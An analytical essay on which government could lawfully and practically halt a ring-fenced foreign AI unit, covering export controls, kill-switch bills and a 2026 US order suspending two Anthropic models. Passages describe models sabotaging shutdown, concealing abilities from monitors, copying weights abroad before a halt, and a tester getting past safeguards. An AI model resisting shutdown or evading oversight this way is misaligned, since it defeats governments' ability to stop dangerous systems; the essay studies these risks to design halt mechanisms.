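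A licence controls a shipment of chips and can set conditions on how the buyer uses them. If Washington refused the next licence, the unit's installed chips would keep working. A unit with 10,000 chips that needed 30,000 for its next training run would have to cancel or shrink the run, but it could keep serving hospitals with the chips it had. The threat of refusal is therefore weaker against a unit that doesn't plan to grow.

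Whichever state controls the supply of chips has the leverage, and that may not be the parent company's home state. If the parent were Japanese, Japan could order it to stop helping the unit, but the United States would have more say over the unit's next chip delivery. The unit would then have to deal with three governments, much as Rosneft's German refineries did.

Controls on weights are newer. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those whose weights are not published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before companies would have had to comply.

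The June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed that the US government could act without that general rule. It was the first known American use of export control powers on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The article warns that foreign employees, contractors and affiliates might count as receiving an export if they used such a model, even indirectly. An automated system that sent questions to the model could cause the same problem.

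If a training unit's engineers used the parent's newest model to write and check code, a directive like the one in June would take that tool away, even if A had said nothing about the training run. The parent also could not send the unit an improved model without permission.

But an export control works best before the export. Once the weights are on a disk in B, the licence office in A can punish the parent and forbid further help, but it can't reach the disk. It could make the parent demand that the unit delete them, but the managers in B would decide whether to obey, and B's government might forbid them to.

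Host states are seeking their own powers. The EU's proposals of June 2026 include emergency powers to override chipmakers' contracts, according to Tech Times. These might get a European unit its chips sooner if the manufacturer was free to sell them, but would not help if the sale needed an American licence that had not been granted.

### Stopping one copy

A host state that wants the work to end has the opposite problem, because B can shut the unit down within minutes but the parent's copy in A will keep running. People in B may even be able to use that copy over the internet. If the parent has also licensed the model to customers who run it on their own machines, B's police would have stopped only one of perhaps hundreds of copies.

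Copies are also quick to make. A model with a trillion one-byte numbers fits in a terabyte. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, someone could send the whole file abroad in about 13 minutes. If B's minister announced a halt at noon and inspectors arrived at one o'clock, the unit could have sent the file four times before they got there.

Measures against a foreign cut-off can make an AI unit harder to halt. Microsoft's spare code in Switzerland protects its European customers from an American order, because partners could use it to keep services running. If an AI company stored spare weights in a third country for the same reason, the hospitals in B would be safer from a cut-off by A's government, but B's government would have one more copy to deal with if it later decided that the model was too dangerous to run.

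Publishing a model's weights removes most of the remaining control over it. Microsoft offers its customers more than 11,000 AI models, including open-source ones. If the unit in B ran a model whose weights anyone could download, an order to halt the unit would only inconvenience its customers, because no government could find and switch off all the other copies.

A halt in B has the best chance of ending a training run, as long as the unit has kept its checkpoints in B. If the unit sends one to the parent every night, the parent loses only about half a day's progress from a halt at noon and can resume in A as soon as it finds enough chips. B could forbid the unit to send any checkpoints abroad, so that a halt would end the work. The parent would then have much less reason to lend the unit its code and researchers, since it would not get the model they were helping to build.

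## Whose halt order would bind a ring-fenced AI unit

A government with an AI unit's machines, managers and only checkpoint on its own soil has a good case that its halt order is the one that counts. If B, the host state in the running example, made that case in full, it would rely on five premises:

1. The ring-fence gives B authority over the unit.
2. That authority includes halting AI work.
3. The home state, A, cannot lawfully or practically countermand B's halt order.
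4. The unit's managers would comply with B.
5. Halting the unit stops the work that matters.

If all five are true, B's halt order binds the unit in all four senses: authority, reach, obedience and effect. But the argument covers only B's halt orders, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't settle what happens when A orders a halt and B wants the work to continue.

### Authority over the unit, and authority to stop it

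The parent's consent supports the first premise. A parent that signs a proxy agreement or a CFIUS contract accepts the host state's oversight, while a British final order rests on an Act of Parliament. But each instrument gives authority only for a limited purpose. DCSA protects secrets and classified contracts, while CFIUS and the British minister may address only risks that come from a deal. A model that becomes dangerous for reasons unrelated to its owner falls outside all of these purposes. As a sovereign state, B can pass a law covering every AI company on its territory, but its authority would then come from that law and not from the ring-fence.

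The draft Project Texas agreement, in which TikTok offered the US government the power to suspend its whole service, is the best evidence that a host state's authority can include halting AI work. The wording of section 26 of the UK Act is also wide enough for a halt clause. But the US government never signed TikTok's draft, and neither the proxy template, nor CFIUS's published examples, nor the British notices contain a general power to halt ordinary work. A defender of the argument could reply that governments only have to ask for one. The US Steel golden share does show that a government with enough bargaining power can get unusual rights over a company's operations, although there it got the right to forbid a stop. Bargaining power helps a government that is still negotiating, but not one that approved a deal three years ago without asking for the power to halt work.

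### Countermands and disobedience

A's police cannot enter B to restart the unit's machines. American courts sometimes excuse a company for conduct that a foreign government compelled on its own territory, so a parent in the United States might escape punishment for obeying B's halt order. These are good reasons to think A could not countermand the order directly.

A could still punish B for the order by blocking chips and software updates, or by putting sanctions on the unit like those that nearly stopped Rosneft's German refineries. The Dutch minister suspended his Nexperia order after 50 days, partly because of Chinese pressure. B can answer that it would still decide whether to give in. That power is enough for a halt of a week or two while engineers examine a model. A permanent halt would require B to withstand the pressure for years, which some governments could not do.

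The unit's managers have strong reasons to obey B, because they live there. Under a British final order, they could go to prison for up to five years for refusing. Nexperia's managers in Dongguan ignored the head office that formally controlled them and sided with the old owner, which was in the country where they lived and worked and had the support of that country's government. Their case suggests that B's managers would usually obey B, although they could stay loyal to the parent, especially if they owned its shares.

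Managers who obey a halt order may be unable to carry it out if the model interferes with the shutdown. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction among the incidents that would trigger its emergency powers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their models showed that they could carry out attacks without human instruction, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. B could still cut the power to the site, but this would not stop a copy the model had already sent elsewhere.

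### What a halt in B would leave running

If the only checkpoint of a training run is in B, a halt in B ends the run. With a finished model, the parent's copy in A keeps working after a halt in B.

If B only wants to protect people in B, it might not mind that copies elsewhere keep running. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while people elsewhere kept using it. The authority didn't need to stop the copies in America, because it was concerned with Italian users.

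That answer fails for a model that could help someone design a pathogen or break into banks, because criminals could use A's copy to attack people in B. B would most want a halt in these cases, so the claim that halting the unit stops the work that matters is the weakest part of the argument.

### The two conflicts under three instruments

Suppose the unit has its own data centre, engineers and copy of the weights in country B, but still receives software updates from its parent in country A. Country B is the United States in the cases of the proxy agreement and the Project Texas-style contract, and the United Kingdom in the case of the final order.

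**Proxy agreement.** If Washington wants a halt and A wants the work to continue, the Pentagon can threaten the company's clearance and ask the proxy holders to halt the work, and they may well agree. A cannot stop them through the parent, whose consent rights cover steps such as dissolving or selling the business but not idling a data centre for a month. If the proxy holders refuse and the company earns little from classified work, the model keeps running.

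If A orders the halt instead, the proxy holders must reject the parent's demand. The parent can still withhold updates or ask for the whole company to be dissolved, a request the Pentagon could resist.

Under a contract like Project Texas, Washington could suspend the service if the unit broke a listed rule, but not just because the model had turned out to be dangerous. A could order a halt through the parent, which still writes the software and owns the unit. Training would probably fail within weeks of the parent's engineers leaving, though a finished model could run for much longer. The parent might also close the unit, unless the contract obliged it to keep operating.

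Under a UK final order, the minister could order a halt if the order contained a valid halt clause, or could try to add one by varying the order. If A ordered the halt, the parent could lawfully close the unit unless the minister had already required the unit to keep operating in Britain. Under such a requirement, managers who obeyed A would commit an offence unless a court accepted A's command as a reasonable excuse.

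| | B orders a halt; A wants the work to continue | A orders a halt; B wants the work to continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit under a proxy agreement | Stops if the proxy holders agree | Continues, but may lose updates |
| Unit under a Project Texas-style contract | Stops if a listed trigger applies | Training probably stops within weeks; a finished model stops later, or at once if the parent closes the unit |
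| Unit under a UK final order | Stops if the order has a valid halt clause | Continues if the order requires it; otherwise the parent can close it |
| The parent's own copy in A | Continues | Stops |

If the ring-fence is tight and each country has a copy of a finished model, the model stops everywhere only when both governments want it to.

### When a ring-fence protects work that the home state wants stopped

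Without a ring-fence, A could stop both copies by itself. It would order the parent to halt, and the parent would tell its subsidiary to do the same. A tight ring-fence blocks the instruction to the subsidiary by taking away the parent's votes, passwords and authority over the staff. B wants these removed because it fears that A could use them to spy or cause damage, but A would also need them to stop a dangerous model.

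B gains much less power to halt the unit than A loses, because B's police could already reach the site and B could already pass laws on AI. The main effect of ring-fencing on halting is that only one government can stop the unit, instead of two.

Whether limiting halt orders to one government is bad depends on how often governments are right. Suppose each government independently has an 80% chance of ordering a halt when a model is dangerous and a 10% chance when it is safe. If either government can stop the unit, a dangerous model gets stopped 96% of the time and a safe one 19% of the time. If only government B can stop it, the figures are 80% and 10%. The ring-fence roughly halves the chance that a safe model is stopped, but makes it five times as likely, 20% instead of 4%, that a dangerous model keeps running. Real governments share intelligence and copy each other's mistakes, so their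 decisions are not independent and the true difference would be smaller.

Host states have overridden home states' halt orders before. In June 1982 the United States forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Dresser France, an American-owned subsidiary, had compressors ready to ship. The French government ordered it to deliver them, and they left in August. The United States then barred Dresser France from receiving American goods and technology, but lifted the pipeline controls in November. The American order failed to stop the shipment even though no ring-fence separated the subsidiary from its parent.

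The French trailer case of 1965 ended similarly. The court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company so that it would deliver the trailers, and the US Treasury accepted that the American parent no longer had control. A ring-fence could give an AI developer the same defence in advance. If A ordered it to halt all its work, it could truthfully reply that it had no power over the unit in B. A developer that expected a halt order at home would have a reason to move its most controversial work into a ring-fenced unit abroad.

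A could best prevent this before the weights leave, by refusing an export licence unless B agreed that the unit would also obey A's halt orders. If B rejected that condition, it would have to do without the model.

Some host governments have already seen why they might want a protected copy. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had affected British customers and raised the issue of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report. A ring-fenced British unit with its own copy could have kept Fable 5 running. That would have spared British users a pointless interruption if the American government had overreacted, as Anthropic believed, but it would have left the British copy available to attackers if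 the government was right about the danger.

### The government order behind the Fable 5 suspension

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order of 12 June in an "is informed" letter, which tells one company it needs a licence and takes effect immediately. The order covered the export, reexport and in-country transfer of both models, including to any foreign person worldwide, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order lasted 18 days.

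The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified it, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had got past Fable's safeguards. He said this made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find.

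The legal basis was uncertain too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreigners generally. The essay doubts that using a model over the internet is an export, because the user receives an answer and never sees the weights. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could argue that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, but under its own rules, potential access alone to a technology is not a release of it. On 23 June, at least one company sued over the order.

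These doubts would protect a ring-fenced unit less if it had its own copy of the weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, because they are the technology itself. American export rules can also apply to a product after it leaves the United States. If the unit in B gave its weights to another local company, that could count as an in-country transfer and require an American licence. But if the unit kept using them as before, the Commerce Department might struggle to identify a new transfer it could forbid.

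The government allowed Anthropic to restore limited access to Mythos 5, Engadget reported. A few days later, Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The government therefore obtained a worldwide halt and changes to the product, though it had formally required only a licence.

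### Requests and voluntary pauses

Governments can sometimes get a company to restrict a model by asking, without issuing an order. Washington asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A company may agree to such a request partly because it expects an order if it refuses. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused a request and then received an order.

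When Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, it decided what to stop and could change its mind without asking anyone or facing a penalty for resuming early. A government that orders a halt, by contrast, decides how long it lasts and can apply the same order to competitors.

A ring-fence can also block a voluntary pause. Suppose the parent in A finds that its new training method makes models deceptive and stops using it. The parent can warn the unit in B, but under a proxy-style agreement it cannot make the unit stop. The unit's directors might accept the warning and stop, or they might carry on because they suspect that the parent wants to weaken a rival inside its own group or is acting on A's instructions.

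### General powers to stop AI work

A host state may not need a ring-fence to halt a unit if it already has a general power over AI.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses, by up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it would probably not cover a unit that only trained models for its parent.

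China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Regulators can also have services from abroad blocked in China. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public there.

The American AI Kill Switch Act, which Digital Policy Alert (2026) records as introduced on 23 July, would create a more direct power. The Secretary of Homeland Security could use it after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

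- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down a model;
- unintended conduct by a model that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by a model of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system; or
- loss of control, in which a model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary could then order the company to stop running the model, cut off its users or shut it down. The bill does not name training. It also requires that an incident has already happened, so a laboratory's discovery that its next model might be dangerous would not be enough.

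Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would reach AI through rules on computer networks. Clause 43 would let a minister direct a regulated company to remove, disable or modify equipment if a compromise of its network, or the threat of one, endangered national security. Narayan told a House of Commons committee that the government lacked powers to require such action, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). The bill would cover a data centre that a company runs only for itself if the centre's computers could draw at least 10 megawatts, Mondaq reports. A unit with 10,000 modern AI chips could well pass that threshold.

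Some MPs wanted an explicit power to shut down data centres and AI systems. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed New Clause 12 with the backing of Control AI, a campaign group, according to Computer Weekly. The clause would have applied when a minister reasonably believed that an AI system had helped to compromise a network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the clause in full. When Lord Clement-Jones proposed a kill switch in the House of Lords, the government resisted it, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", Mondaq reports.

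The government instead tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and punish those that did not comply. Those powers could help a minister find out that a model was dangerous, but would not let the minister halt it.

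The general powers are therefore better suited to halting a service than a training run, although a halt in B is most likely to end a training run. The EU and Chinese rules probably don't apply to training alone, and it is unclear whether the House bill would.

These laws and bills also work without proxy boards or security agreements. So does Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal that governments be able to block a model's deployment if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein, who discusses that proposal, wants Congress to set standards and a process for any licensing system. A ring-fence could add to such a law by putting people inside the company whose first duty is to the host state and who would see a problem before an outside regulator did.

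### What a halt agreement would have to say

Suppose governments A and B want to let the unit open and agree in advance how either of them could stop it. They would need an agreement with each other, with matching duties for the parent and the unit. A contract with the parent would not be enough, because the parent cannot promise that A will not give a contrary order.

The incidents that serve as triggers in the House bill are fairly easy to recognise, but they happen late. A power to act on any suspicion would let a government step in early, but the government could abuse it in a trade dispute. One compromise would allow a 72-hour halt on reasonable suspicion, and a longer one only if the government showed evidence of a listed danger. The list should include dangerous results in the laboratory's own tests, so that the government doesn't have to wait for deaths before acting.

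The unit needs to know, at any hour, who has the authority to order a halt. Other government departments did not review the June order, and Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that it needed no such review, according to S&P Global. In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress asked who in the administration would decide whether Anthropic could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The agreement should name one office in each country, with a deputy, and give both offices the same technical advisers. Sharing advisers would make it harder for either side to base a halt on a personal quarrel or an unsupported claim.

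An order to "stop the model" might not cover training, internal testing or a customer's copy. The agreement should list these separately and cover every copy that the parent or the unit controls, in both countries. The House bill would require a company to preserve the weights after a halt. This would make a restart possible and help investigators, but the governments would have to agree where to keep the weights and who could access them.

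If hospitals depend on the model, the scope clause should let them move to an older one. The House bill suggests the same kind of fallback for operations that depend on a halted system. B would have less reason to resist A's halt order if its hospitals could keep working.

**Verification.** Under the House bill, the company would have to confirm that it had obeyed the order, and officials would check by audit, remote data or a visit. An agreement between A and B would also have to let each government inspect the other's site. Otherwise B might halt its copy while A only claimed to have halted the parent's. New Clause 12 would have required data centres to have secure communication channels and hold regular emergency exercises. A drill in both countries would show, for instance, if the unit's machines kept running for an hour after the parent's had stopped.

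Anthropic got its models back after adding safeguards, but nobody had published a test it had to pass. The House bill has no restart clause. New Clause 12 would have required an incident report and measures to prevent a repeat before a data centre reopened. A and B could require the same. They could also let a halt expire after 30 days unless the government that ordered it renewed it with new evidence. Renewal could need the support of an independent panel, because that government should not be the only judge of its own evidence.

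The two governments would have to decide in advance which order prevails. If B's orders always came first, A would be unlikely to license the weights. If A's came first, a foreign government could switch off B's unit during a crisis. They could instead agree that, for the first 30 days, a valid halt order from either government prevails over any order to continue. After that, they would need to agree on an extension or accept the panel's decision.

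This rule favours caution, and either government could misuse it to pressure the other. The time limit reduces that danger, and the panel could order a government to pay compensation for a baseless halt. The rule's main advantage is that managers would know what to do if either authorised office ordered a halt. They would stop both copies first and leave the argument to the governments.

### Precedents for ranking two governments' orders

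Governments often decide which orders take priority within their own law. Clause 44 of the British cyber bill would give a minister's national security direction priority over a company's other statutory duties. It could settle which British rule a British manager should follow, but it could not oblige a foreign government to accept the result.

Blocking laws go further, but they still put the local order first without the other country's agreement. The EU forbids its companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and China's commerce ministry can forbid compliance with foreign laws that it considers unjustified. Such laws can leave a company facing punishment whichever order it follows.

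In another field, the 1951 agreement on the status of NATO forces ranks the claims of the home and host countries when a soldier stationed abroad breaks the laws of both. The home country has the first right to prosecute offences committed on duty, and the host country has it for most others. Either can give up that right. A and B could also rank their claims by type, giving B the last word on the unit's effect on local services and A the last word on theft of its weights. However, a dangerous model could raise both issues at once.

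Under the agreement between Britain and the United States on access to electronic data, in force since 2022, one government can demand data directly from a company in the other country. If the company objects and the governments cannot settle the matter, the company's own government can decide that the agreement does not cover that demand. That government therefore has a final say, but only over handing over data.

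The rule for the Channel Tunnel comes closest to favouring a halt. Under the 1986 treaty between Britain and France, either government can close the tunnel without the other's permission in exceptional circumstances, such as a terrorist attack, though it should consult the other first if there is time. Each government accepted the risk that the other would close the tunnel, and each would lose money by closing it.

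When one country shuts its end of a tunnel, the tunnel closes for everyone, but a halt in B leaves A's copy of the model running. The AI agreement would therefore have to commit each government to stopping the copy on its own soil when the other calls a halt, a commitment the tunnel treaty did not need.
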